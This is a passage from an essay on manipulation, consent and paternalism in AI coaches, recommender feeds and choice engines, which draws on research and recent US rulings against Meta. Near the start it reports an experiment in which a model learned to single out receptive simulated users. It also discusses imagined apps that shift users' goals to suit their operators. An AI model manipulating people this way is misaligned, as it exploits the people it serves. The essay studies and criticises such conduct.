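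"Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems" concluded in 2023 that nobody could rule out AI systems learning to manipulate people without their designers intending it, and that precautions were probably warranted. The experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which a model learned to single out receptive simulated users, has since strengthened that conclusion. Manipulation by commercial feeds is still hard for outside researchers to study, because companies rarely give them access to their systems and have little to gain from a finding of manipulation.

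### When software can predict every response

A more general argument suggests that a sufficiently capable system couldn't avoid deciding for Ruth, however well its designers meant. Suppose the coach can predict her perfectly. If it mentions the race before her knees, she will enter, and if it mentions her knees first, she won't. If it mentions both, one has to come first. It can also predict what she will do if it says nothing, so whatever it does, it picks the outcome.

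*Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, a post on an online AI alignment forum, works through this problem with a real decision. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a satellite warning of five incoming nuclear missiles and decided not to report it to his superiors. Our knowing today what he decided doesn't make his decision any less free. Suppose we also learned that he would have reported the missiles if he had eaten eggs that morning instead of porridge. That is more unsettling, but it still only adds to what we know. Now suppose somebody gave him the porridge to bring about his decision. This seems like manipulation, although Petrov ate the same breakfast and had the same thoughts.

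So prediction alone doesn't take away anyone's freedom. If Ruth's daughter knows that Ruth will order the soup, Ruth still chooses it. The threat to freedom seems to come from someone using the prediction to get a particular result. The post therefore proposes a kind of indifference, in which an AI butler may know how breakfast will affect Petrov's decision but must ignore this when deciding what to serve. This resembles a proposal Byrnes discusses, that an AI should have no aim about what a person ends up wanting.

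The proposal rightly separates unavoidable influence from deliberate influence, because the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't excuse every deliberate use of it. Defenders of gentle steering sometimes argue that because a surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, choosing the order on purpose can't be manipulative. The Encyclopedia gives a counterexample. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, but a passenger on his way to a job interview is still to blame if he deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes.

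But complete indifference would be a bad rule for a coach. One commenter on the post compares it to negligence, arguing that a cook who served eggs knowing they would lead to a nuclear launch would share the blame. If the coach can predict that a certain phrasing will lead Ruth to run on an injured knee, it should take that into account. People also hire therapists and fitness instructors partly because they want their decisions influenced.

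Two other suggestions in the comments seem more promising. One is to ask if the outcome depends on what the person wanted. If a shopper asks an AI for help with buying shoes and ends up with the blue pair whatever her tastes were, the AI was probably manipulating her. The coach should worry us if it would have talked Ruth into the race whether she loved competing or hated it. The test needs some care, because facts can also lead to the same outcome whatever the person wanted. If the shop has only blue shoes, everyone who buys a pair with an honest assistant's help will also end up with blue ones.

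The other suggestion is disclosure. The butler could tell Petrov how each breakfast would affect him, so that he could resist the effect if he wanted to. The coach could tell Ruth that people who hear about the race first tend to enter it. A perfect predictor would still know the outcome in advance, because it would know how she would respond to being told, but the outcome would depend partly on what she thinks of the influence. The commenter who suggests this accepts that explanation has limits when the AI is much more intelligent than the person.

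No existing fitness app can predict Ruth this well, but the argument doesn't depend on perfect prediction. An operator that knows one word order raises race entries from 20% to 30% has made a choice for a tenth of its users, even if it can't tell which ones.

### Turning the idea into rules

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone in order to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which uses honest, rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. It calls the distinction "contentious" in practice because researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. The report's definition is close to the hidden-influence view, but the word "full" makes it much broader, since hardly anyone fully understands how an advertisement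 or a good teacher affects them.

This disagreement causes practical problems for developers. The report notes that software can't monitor a chatbot for manipulation until someone has decided what counts as manipulation. Developers could train models to say only true things, but that can accidentally reward subtler deception, and true statements can also mislead. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling her about recent crashes. Developers could also train models to promote users' well-being or autonomy, but a model would have to choose between what a user wants now and what she would want on reflection. Strict limits on influence could also make AI less useful for teaching.

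A developer can explain why a model should avoid manipulation instead of relying only on exact rules. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Explanations are useful here because manipulation is hard to define exactly, and a model can apply the reason for avoiding it to cases that no definition anticipated. But outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the model has broken a rule. A company could explain the general aim and also forbid clear cases, such as lying to a user about her risk of injury or saving offers for the hours when she is least able to refuse them.

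### Honest influence that takes over

Suppose the operator follows all this advice. Every Monday the coach proposes a new goal for Ruth. It explains why the goal would suit her, mentions the drawbacks, reminds her that the company earns more if she stays subscribed, and accepts a refusal. The goals are sensible and she agrees to nearly all of them. By October she is faster and sleeps better, but she hasn't thought of a goal of her own since the spring.

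None of the four accounts would count this as manipulation. The coach hid nothing from Ruth, encouraged her to think, caused no false beliefs or unsuitable feelings, and showed her its reasons. Honest influence can still be excessive. The Encyclopedia mentions someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has said she doesn't want them and has every right to decide for herself. He is influencing her too much, but he isn't manipulating her. Ruth never asked the coach to stop, so she can't make that complaint either.

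Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that the harm from emotionally engaging chatbots often comes from the pattern of a relationship, even when each reply is appropriate. In one pattern they describe, decisions gradually move from the user to the system. An auditor who checked the coach's messages one at a time would find nothing wrong.

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) argues that an AI system assists someone only if it helps her advance the plans and projects that matter to her, so bringing her some other benefit is not enough. The coach might fail this standard. Ruth took up running so that she could walk in the hills with her daughter. The goals the coach set have been good for her, but they have filled most of her Saturdays, and she and her daughter have been to the hills only once since March.

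## Whether consent makes it acceptable

Ruth agreed to nearly every goal her coach proposed. Agreement usually settles whether an act is acceptable. For example, a surgeon who cuts into her knee commits assault unless she has agreed to it. But it isn't obvious that agreement works the same way when she agrees to a change in what she wants.

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) explain in *Can AI be Consentful?* that valid consent in medicine has to come from someone who is able to decide, understands what she is agreeing to and acts voluntarily. European data protection law also requires consent to be specific and lets people withdraw it at any time. These conditions suit treatments and personal data fairly well. Ruth can judge a knee operation by the values she had when she signed the form, but if an AI coach changes her aims over a year, she may judge the coaching by different values.

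The information condition is easy to meet for a small instrumental goal, such as running five kilometres by June. Ruth can learn what the training involves, how the company makes money and how other users got on. The condition is harder to meet for a new final goal, because she can't know beforehand what it will be like to care about it. The philosopher L. A. Paul uses the term transformative experience for events that change a person's core values. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) gives the example of a man deciding whether to adopt a child. He now prefers his life with close friends and a volunteering job, but he knows that as a parent he would prefer raising the child. He can't determine which of these preferences to use by gathering more information.

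Capacity can change from week to week. Xu and colleagues point out that someone who isn't vulnerable in January may become vulnerable by March, after a diagnosis, a divorce or the loss of a job. A person who is hard to fool about facts may also be easily drawn into an attachment. So Ruth's agreement when she installed the app is weak evidence about her state on a lonely Sunday night in March.

Withdrawal is the condition of consent that changes most. Ruth can delete the app in a few seconds, but she'll still want to run a marathon. She may also no longer want to withdraw, because the app has changed the values that would have given her a reason to.

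### Alice and the junk food

An example from Carroll and colleagues makes withdrawal harder still. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to forget all that and help her order fast food.

If people may withdraw consent whenever they like, the assistant should place the order when Alice asks. But she told it to refuse because she expected to ask, so an assistant that always gives in is no use to her.

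Pettigrew analyses a similar problem with social media. At one o'clock, his first choice is to spend five minutes online, his second is to stay off, and his last is to spend half an hour there. Once he has logged on, half an hour becomes his first choice. After he logs off, his original preferences return. If he foresees this, he can stay off, but that gets him only his second choice. He does better by installing software that logs him off after five minutes.

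The software works by taking away an option he'll want at five past one. Many philosophers think that losing such options reduces a person's autonomy. Pettigrew replies that this depends on whether we mean the autonomy of the man at that moment, who loses a choice, or of the man over the whole afternoon, who gets the choice he largely endorses. Pettigrew leaves open which should take priority.

Earlier plans should not always win. A person who had to follow whatever plan she once made could never act on a new preference, and Pettigrew sees no reason to give "the dead hand of the past" that much control. He notes that we side with the earlier preference most readily when the change is brief and ends when the temptation does.

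In Alice's case, then, the assistant should keep to her earlier instruction if she asks for a burger at eleven at night after a bad day. It should drop the instruction if her doctor has told her that her results are normal and she has wanted to eat out with friends for three weeks. The assistant often won't know which case it is dealing with, but it could decline that night and drop the instruction if she still wants that at noon the next day. A delay stops most passing urges without holding her to a decision she has abandoned, and she could choose its length when she gives the instruction.

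The assistant should also disregard the instruction if following it would defeat its purpose, for example if Alice's blood sugar were dangerously low and only sweets were available. How firmly the assistant should refuse depends on how much it controls. Alice can walk to the burger bar by herself, so a refusal is only a small obstacle. An assistant that also controlled her bank card would need much stronger reasons to refuse.

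Carroll and colleagues add a second version, in which Alice's assistant learned in training that soothing her worries about her health would satisfy her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly, but she feels no guilt and is truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the instruction.

### Why later approval proves little

Nudges change how options appear while leaving all of them available. Their defenders often argue that a nudge is legitimate if the person would later judge herself better off for it. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, admits that this standard is ambiguous and separates three kinds of case. In the first, the nudge helps people get what they already clearly wanted. In the second, it helps them overcome a lack of self-control. In the third, people would be content with either outcome,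 or the nudge itself produces the preference by which they judge it.

Approval is good evidence when we can check it against an earlier preference. If Ruth wanted to get fit, and is now fit and pleased about it, the app probably helped her. If the nudge produced the preference, we have no earlier preference to check her approval against. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that later approval can't settle life-changing decisions, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. If the app's users took up racing, similar people without the app took up gardening, and both groups were glad, their gladness wouldn't show that either group had done better.

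In an extreme example from Pettigrew, a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get a man to adopt a child he doesn't want. He comes to love the child, and when officials reveal what they did, he says he is happy they did it.

One remedy is to require approval beforehand as well, but Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, shows that this isn't enough. Suppose a man values a life as a parent at 128 and a child-free life at 120. If he adopts, he'll value them at only 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood both before and after, yet adopting leaves him with a life he hardly values. Pettigrew therefore proposes that people average the values of their present and future selves. With three quarters of the weight on the present, parenthood comes to

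¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99,

which is less than the 120 he gets by staying child-free, so nobody should nudge him to adopt.

Suppose the man who doesn't want a child now values parenthood at 8 and a child-free life at 12, but would value parenthood at 128 once he had adopted. The method then gives parenthood a weighted average of ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, and Pettigrew accepts that a government could legitimately nudge the man towards it.

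This rule would be dangerous to apply to software that can affect how strong the later preference is. Suppose Ruth values a year of hill walks at 12 and a year of racing at 8. With the same weights, racing wins as soon as the app gets her to value it at more than 24. If she gave her future self only a twentieth of the weight, the app would have to get her above 88, which is harder but still possible. Pettigrew lets people ignore a future self whose values they find morally abhorrent. We could add another exception for values that a system produced to suit its operator, but then we'd need to know how Ruth came by her values, as Christman's account of autonomy requires.

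Regret is usually more informative than approval. A system that pleases people by changing them will tend to produce approval, so if Ruth still regrets what happened, something has probably gone wrong. It also helps to ask about the method because, as Pettigrew notes, someone can be glad she made a choice but not that somebody nudged her into it.

### Learning to value something new

People can sometimes validly agree to a change in their values. For example, people set out to appreciate classical music before they enjoy it. Aeon's *How the philosophical paradox of aspiration is resolved* uses this example in presenting the work of the philosopher Agnes Callard, who calls the activity aspiration. In her essay *Proleptic Reasons*, she argues that learning to value something new can't be explained as satisfying the values one already has.

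Suppose Ruth joins a choir because a friend goes and because she suspects there is something in Bach's music that she can't yet appreciate. Callard would say that she has a single reason with two sides, one that appeals to her as she is and one that belongs to the person she is trying to become. People certainly do behave like this, and it seems sensible, though a sceptic might doubt that we need a special kind of reason to explain it.

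Aspiration also takes time. Thomason explains in a review of *Aspiration* that people don't usually leap into parenthood. They imagine it, spend time with children and try to find out what it would be like, and the decision is one step in a longer process. This makes the information condition less demanding. Ruth doesn't have to know at the start what loving Bach is like, because she finds out gradually and can leave the choir at any point.

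So it matters whether she was trying to change. If she had told her coach that she wanted to become someone who enjoys running, a feed of running videos would have been the help she asked for. But she wanted to get up the stairs without losing her breath, and her wish to run a marathon came from videos she watched for other reasons.

Still, aspiring to something makes a person easier to exploit. DemystifySci's *Become your future self* quotes Callard's view that "aspirants are characteristically needy people", since they can see that their own ideas of what is valuable fall short. A beginner can't easily tell a good teacher from a bad one. If the coach tells Ruth that real runners enter a race every month, she may believe it. She would be safer if she also heard from others, such as a running club or a friend who has run for years and never entered a race.

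### When everyone else has joined

Someone can freely agree to use a product and still wish it didn't exist. Suppose Ruth's running club starts arranging its outings through the app, where members compare streaks and daily targets. She rates her life in the club before the app at 10. With everyone else on the app, she rates joining them at 7 and staying off it at 3. She joins without being deceived or threatened. Her choice shows that she prefers joining to staying off, but the app has still made her worse off, because her rating has dropped from 10 to 7.

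Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for this pattern among more than 1,000 American college students. They asked users how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, first alone and then if the researchers also asked other students at their university to do so. They also asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for all participating students to leave together. To encourage honest answers, the researchers said they would later draw an amount at random and make real offers based on each student's answers.

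| Average value for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users want for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users want when others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Amount all students, including non-users, would pay for everyone to leave | $43 | $9 |

These figures come from the researchers' later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026). Only 5% of students said they would prefer a world without map apps, so the answers about social media don't just express a dislike of phones. Among users who wanted their network off the platform, fear of missing out was the most common main reason for staying, given by 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram.

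The evidence that traps exist is good, but how many people are in them is less clear. On the money measure, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would rather everyone left. When asked directly whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. Which platform appears to trap more people therefore depends on the measure. According to the 2023 draft of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, the researchers promised to carry out the mass departure only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and participants thought this about 45% likely for Instagram. The students' answers also may not represent those of older users.

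Traps also occur outside AI and social media. In a separate survey for the draft, 44% of people who had bought luxury brands for themselves said they would prefer a world without any such brands. Traps don't depend on addiction either. *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) reports research at the University of New South Wales which found that a platform can keep people simply because leaving is worse than staying.

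An operator can profit from this by making life worse for people who stay away. If Ruth's app hid the club's meeting place from non-members, the value of staying off it might fall from 3 to 1, and more people would join even though the app hadn't improved. Asking each member for clearer consent wouldn't help, because each would still be right to join. Deciding as a club could help, because Ruth would lose much less if everyone moved back to a group email than if she went alone. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that people valued other social apps substantially more when a ban would remove everyone from TikTok than when only they left.

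### Targets set by software at work

Refusing can also cost money. *More than just a game* (Kim and Werbach, 2016) describes LiveOps, a company whose 20,000 independent agents answered customer service calls from home. LiveOps gave them points and badges for training and for their performance on calls, and displayed their scores on leaderboards visible to all of them.

Suppose Marta does similar work. Software sets her a target of nine calls an hour, and the agents at the top of the table get first choice of shifts. She can hide the table, but she then gets the shifts nobody else wants and earns £60 a week less. When she clicks "accept", she has the capacity to decide and may fully understand the rules. But if she needs the £60, her click is weak evidence that she wants to play.

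Kim and Werbach doubt that informed consent is enough when workers can avoid the game only by quitting, and they point out that job advertisements don't always mention it. In their view, most products like fitness apps don't take unfair advantage of anyone, because a runner who dislikes one app can choose another. Changing employers is much harder, and even a voluntary agreement can be unfair. They give the example of a ship's master in danger at sea who agreed to pay £1,000 because the only vessel nearby would not rescue him for less.

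Some games at work seem harmless, though. Microsoft once made a game of checking its software in different languages, and 45,000 participants reviewed over half a million dialog boxes on top of their normal duties. Many said they enjoyed it. The company got most of the financial benefit, but people who join in for fun may not mind.

A newer objection is that the games change workers' motives. Miller, in *Study Finds That Workplace Gamification Erodes Employee Moral Agency*, summarises a 2026 paper in which Kim argues that badges and rankings lead people to act for the reward instead of the purpose of the work. The actions may "remain right in outcome but become defective in moral quality". One of Kim's cases is a pharmaceutical help desk where an employee described coming in every night eager to check their badges. Kim uses such cases to illustrate an ethical argument, and doesn't measure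 the erosion described in Miller's headline. The employee could be excited about badges and still care about patients as much as before.

Marta's employer may reasonably pay her to take nine calls an hour, and she can agree to that without caring about her rank. But the argument is right that her employment contract doesn't include consent to let the company change why she does the work. A fair employer could keep the target and let agents switch off the leaderboard without losing shifts or pay. Those who kept it on would then be playing voluntarily, as people do when they play chess.

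### Consent that runs out

Pistilli and Trevelin argue more broadly that people who let companies train AI on their data may help build systems that later narrow their own options. They call this the autonomy trap. Someone who shares her financial history, for example, may contribute to software that later refuses her a loan. Her own autonomous choice then reduces her autonomy in a way she can't foresee when she consents.

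They discuss consent to data use, but the worry applies more directly to Ruth. Each goal she accepts gives the coach more information about what she'll accept next, and gives her less practice at choosing for herself. By October she still agrees every Monday, but her agreement means less than it did in spring.

However, people often limit their future choices by marrying, taking out mortgages or having children, and few people think these decisions are invalid for that reason. Consent is more open to objection when it weakens a person's ability to consent later, particularly if she did not agree to this effect.

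One reply is that Ruth could limit what she agrees to. She could let the coach set only her running distances, and only until the first of June, so that it would have to ask again before bringing up her weight or career. She could also cancel as easily as she signed up, a rule European law already applies to consent to data use.

The time limit is probably the most useful of these protections, because the influence stops unless she renews it, even if she hasn't noticed anything wrong. Specific consent works well for written targets but badly for conversation, since a talk about a job offer can shift her priorities without anyone mentioning them. Cancelling stops further influence but can't restore her old tastes. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a similar problem with data, which is very hard to remove from a model once a company has trained on it.

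Renewal has its own weakness, because by June the coach has spent months changing the person who decides whether to renew. The app could reduce this problem by having Ruth write down in January what she hopes to get from it, and showing her the note before she decides. It could also switch itself off for the two weeks before her decision. In the experiment with the Reddit dilemmas, the shift in people's priorities had almost vanished by the next task, so a break might be enough to undo influence of that kind. If she still wanted to race after two weeks without reminders, and after reading that she had installed the app to go hill-walking with her daughter, her agreement would count for much more.

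## Steering people for their own good, by software and by law

Even if Ruth never gives the careful, renewed agreement that would make the app's influence clearly acceptable, the operator could say that it steers her for her own good, and a government that restricts the app could say the same. Whether either defence works depends partly on whose idea of her good it uses. Suppose Ruth has told the app that she wants to be asleep by midnight, and it stops playing videos at eleven. Philosophers call this means paternalism, because the app interferes with what she does to help her get something she wants. If it also nags her to give up the novels she happily reads until one in the morning, because its designers value sleep more than novels, that is ends paternalism.

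Means paternalism is easier to defend than ends paternalism, but the boundary between them is blurry. Ruth's aim of getting fit leaves open whether she should train for speed now or for healthy knees at seventy, so an app that helps her "get fit" has to decide part of that aim for her. She also wants to sleep and to keep up with her friends' posts, so an app that shuts off the posts settles a conflict between two of her own ends.

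### Mill, nudges and bans

The classic objection to paternalism comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may use force or social pressure against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that her own good is never a sufficient reason. Others may advise her, warn her or plead with her, but she makes the final decision. One of Mill's reasons is that even the most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than outsiders do, so outsiders who interfere will probably get it wrong. Another is that people develop judgment only by making choices, much as they develop muscles by using them.

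Mill did allow a bystander to pull back a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky and the man knows it, he is free to cross.

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler doubted that people choose as well as Mill supposed. In *Nudge* (2008) they pointed out that people tend to stick with preset options and put off saving for retirement. They recommended arranging choices so that the easiest option is usually a good one, while keeping the others cheap and easy to choose. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level is nudging its customers, but banning crisps goes further than a nudge. The cafeteria has to arrange its food in some order, and in an essay excerpted by The Living Library, Sunstein concludes that objecting to nudging in general is pointless, though objecting to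 particular nudges is reasonable.

The philosopher Sarah Conly goes further in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that if people make mistakes as often as the research on nudges suggests, letting them opt out means many will fail to achieve what they themselves want. She would let the state forbid some choices outright, such as smoking, if the ban serves people's own long-term aims, works, and does more good than harm. She also thinks a ban can be more honest than a nudge, which often relies on the same biases that caused the mistakes.

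Mill would let the app show Ruth how much sleep she loses to the videos. Thaler and Sunstein would probably have the feed stop at eleven unless she tapped to continue. Conly could support a lock that nobody can open before morning, if most users really wanted the sleep more than the videos. The lock would be bad for a nurse who comes off shift at eleven and watches a few videos to unwind. Conly can reply that most laws burden somebody. But if software could distinguish Ruth from the nurse, nobody would have to accept that burden.

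### The case for choice engines

In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) hopes AI will do roughly this. He describes "choice engines", tools that ask people about themselves and their preferences and then recommend what to choose. A language model can act as one. He told ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, and it listed breeds that almost perfectly matched his tastes.

He starts with the failures of measures that treat everyone alike. Calorie labels seem to affect people without self-control problems more than people with them, who may just feel ashamed. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show a similar pattern, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing them. Home energy reports save people money on average, but some people would pay not to receive them. A measure can therefore improve average behaviour and still leave people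 worse off overall.

Personalisation can beat a uniform rule even when it is imperfect. Suppose an app could send a bedtime reminder to 1,000 users. It would help 300 of them, who would each gain 4 points on some scale of well-being, and irritate the other 700, who would each lose 2. Sending it to everyone gives a total of 1,200 − 1,400 = −200, while sending it only to the 300 gives 1,200. If the software misclassifies a fifth of each group, the reminder reaches 240 people it helps and 140 it irritates, for a total of 960 − 280 = 680.

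Choice engines might also correct for present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and benefits. Sunstein's example is a car that costs $800 more than the alternative but saves $8,000 over ten years. Many buyers notice the $800 and neglect the savings. An engine could do the calculation for them and label the options good, better and best.

How paternalistic an engine is depends on its design. An engine that lists suitable retirement plans needn't be paternalistic at all. Sunstein calls an engine moderately paternalistic if it makes people click through several warnings before they can pick a plan with high fees, and highly paternalistic if it forbids the plan. He generally favours leaving people free to choose, because they care about different things. In a later paper, *Liberal AI* (2026), he defends such engines on liberal grounds, arguing that they can preserve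 autonomy and respect people's dignity while correcting their mistakes.

The case for steering people is strongest when their goal is clear but they struggle with the arithmetic, as when they compare the running costs of refrigerators. Hardly anyone becomes wiser by making that comparison. But Ruth cannot use arithmetic to work out whether she ought to care about racing or hill walking.

### The case against

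To steer Ruth well, an engine needs information about what she wants, and her clicks are a poor guide. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues, in Frankfurt's terms, that behavioural data can't reveal second-order preferences. Someone who enjoys celebrity gossip and someone who wishes she could stop reading it may click on the same headlines. To respect that difference, a recommender would almost have to ask its users what they want it to recommend. The paper proposes that it should also explain why they are seeing each item.

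But many people don't want to answer a questionnaire before they watch a video. Sunstein (2017), in *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic*, points out that making people decide when they would rather not also overrides their wishes. An engine could start from a reasonable default and ask only when the answer is important. Ruth wouldn't mind the app guessing which music she likes to run to, but she might mind it guessing whether she wants to lose weight.

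Engines may also make mistakes. Sunstein accepts that AI could show the same biases as people, or new ones nobody has anticipated.

Another complaint is that steering treats adults as incompetent. Whether it does depends a good deal on who chose the steering. If Ruth sets an eleven o'clock limit, the app that enforces it is following her instructions, as in the earlier cases of people binding their future selves. If the app imposes the limit because people like her usually can't cope, she has reason to feel insulted, even if the prediction is accurate. A prediction that is accurate for a group may also be wrong about her.

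Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* presents Sunstein's central argument as the claim that AI can know better than the person choosing. Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek trusted people to choose for themselves because they knew best, and an AI that knows better undermines that reason. The essay says a choice engine's "greatest danger is that it works". Mill's other reason still holds, because a person gets no practice at choosing when an engine always chooses well for her. How much she loses depends on what it chooses. Software could pick good refrigerators for her all her life and do her little harm, but if it also picked her goals, she might become unable to tell whether they were good.

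The objection about profit is more practical. Ruth's operator might earn a commission on race entries, and an engine that steers her towards her own good can use the same data to steer her towards a race. Sunstein also worries that his retirement engine could enrol workers in plans with high fees, and he wants legal safeguards against this.

Competition may not solve the problem, even if people can switch to an engine that serves them better. Schleef (2026) tested part of this in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, measuring people's preferences and then having them make choices with help from personalised algorithms. They chose better with an algorithm that served only their interests than with a biased one. They would pay something for the better algorithm, but they underestimated how much they could gain from it. A later version of the paper adds that the amounts people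 would pay varied widely. So an unbiased engine may be worth more to its users than they are willing to pay, and a free but biased one could attract more users.

### Ranking by what people would ideally want

An operator that wants to help people reach their own goals could rank content by what those people wish they wanted. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built such a system and compared it with one that ranked content by what people were actually drawn to (*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*).

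The researchers first showed 898 people 52 social media posts linking to news articles. The participants rated how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they ideally would want to. The researchers used these ratings to train models to predict both kinds of preference from a person's reactions to other posts. Then 6,488 new people reacted to 42 of the posts, and the researchers recommended each person one of the other ten articles. They randomly assigned people to get the article the models predicted they would most want to read, the one the models predicted they would ideally most want to read, or one picked at random.

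The main analysis covered the 2,504 people whose actual and ideal recommendations differed. The ideal system was more likely to recommend personal finance tips to them, while the actual system was more likely to recommend content about a paternity scandal.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyed the article | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
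| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Only 40% of people chose to read the ideal recommendation, compared with 52% for the actual one. Yet those offered the ideal recommendation were willing to pay about 19% more for the service. Both personalised systems did better than random articles on every measure.

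People in the experiment enjoyed one article more but felt better off after reading the other, which separates enjoyment from benefit more clearly than viewing figures can. Everyone had to read the recommended article, including people who hadn't chosen it, so the ratings don't just come from the keenest readers. In ordinary use, though, only people who clicked on the article would benefit.

The results have limits. Each person judged one article, immediately after reading it, so the results don't show whether they would still be glad of the finance tips a month later. Readers rated even the ideal articles slightly below the middle of the scale for making them better off. An "ideal" preference may also partly reflect what someone thinks a respectable person ought to want. Ruth might ideally want to read about pensions because her sister does, and an app that ranked articles by that wish would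 be imposing her sister's goals on her.

The drop in clicks matters most to a company that sells advertising. Going from 52% to 40% means losing nearly a quarter of them, while people's stated intention to come back rises only slightly. Khambatta and colleagues think companies may need outside incentives to change, and suggest that policymakers could start by encouraging companies to disclose what their algorithms optimise for and to give users more control over it.

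Ranking feeds by people's own values would change them a good deal. When participants in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* set the values they wanted in their feeds, the new order of posts did not correlate with the engagement order. Their existing feeds had expressed values with a personal focus far more strongly than social ones. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) suggests letting people describe several feeds for different purposes, such as news, friends and entertainment. They would then choose a purpose each time they opened a feed. Ruth could open a running feed on Saturday mornings and leave it closed the rest of the week.

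Users may like the results less when somebody else picks the values. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested rankings that promoted what the researchers judged good for society, such as posts that appeal to both Republicans and Democrats. The rankings reduced political hostility by about 0.03 standard deviations, but they also led users to report slightly worse experiences. Much of the benefit of lower hostility goes to other people, so this was only partly paternalism. Still, the result suggests that a feed can be better by an expert's standard without being better for the person using it. Well-intended interventions can also backfire, as when a Chinese platform's sleep reminders led to more use at night.

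### Laws against other people's steering

When a government limits autoplay or late-night notifications, opponents often accuse it of treating citizens like children. That criticism is weaker when a company has spent years learning how to get people to do what the law restricts. It would better fit a law against swimming alone in a cold lake, since nobody else is trying to get the swimmer into the water.

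Mill thought people should be free to gamble, but he was unsure whether others should be free to run gambling houses. He saw good arguments on both sides. One argument for restricting the houses was that people should make their own choices, wise or foolish, with as little interference as possible from those who encourage their inclinations for profit.

A fair test is whether a rule overrides what users would choose without the company's influence. If a law stopped Ruth's app from sending streak warnings after ten at night, she could still run, count her days and open the app whenever she liked. She would lose only messages that the operator had decided to send. A ban on streaks would also affect a learner who relies on one to get through her Portuguese lessons, and she could fairly call it paternalistic. Some limits may even give people what they want but can't get by acting individually.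 Users caught in a collective trap might vote for a restriction that none of them would adopt alone, though it would also bind those who voted against it.

### Verdicts and orders in the United States

American courts have recently considered how far companies are responsible for engagement design. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing apps that harmed young people and for failing to warn them of the dangers. It awarded $6 million to a plaintiff, Kaley, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court over child* (2026), and both companies said they would appeal. In June a California judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

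The largest order came in New Mexico on 6 August. Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that Meta's platforms had contributed substantially to a youth mental health crisis and were a public nuisance, a legal category that also covers polluted rivers. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for repairing the harm, rather than as a fine (First Judicial District Court of New Mexico, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). Of this, $420 million is for treatment, $90 million for screening and the rest for prevention, referrals and administration. The state had based its request on a 15-year plan, which the judge cut to five years. He reduced the sum further because other companies share the blame. A jury had already imposed a separate $375 million penalty for 75,000 violations of consumer law, and the New Mexico Department of Justice puts the total at $942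 million. Meta said it would appeal.

Some of the evidence came from Meta's own research. A 2020 presentation showed "Fewer Notifications" leading to "Fewer Sessions" and then to "Less Time Spent". In 2022 the company reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. This research supports the view that the company was knowingly steering them. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, testified that Meta could have optimised for other things, such as educational goals, well-being or what users said they truly valued.

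California's SB 976 bars platforms from sending minors personalised feeds based on their past behaviour unless a parent consents. It also limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day. Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to block key parts of the law, arguing that choosing what to show is a form of speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*). On 5 August Judge Edward Davila refused, describing a personalised feed as "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests, produced by software that predicts what will keep them scrolling. This preliminary ruling held that the companies were unlikely to win, but did not decide the case.

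Five days later, a federal appeals court let thousands of similar lawsuits proceed, according to CBS News' *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules*. The companies had claimed immunity under Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

### Which of these rules are paternalistic?

The New Mexico and California rules restrict different things.

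| Rule for users under 18 | What it restricts | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
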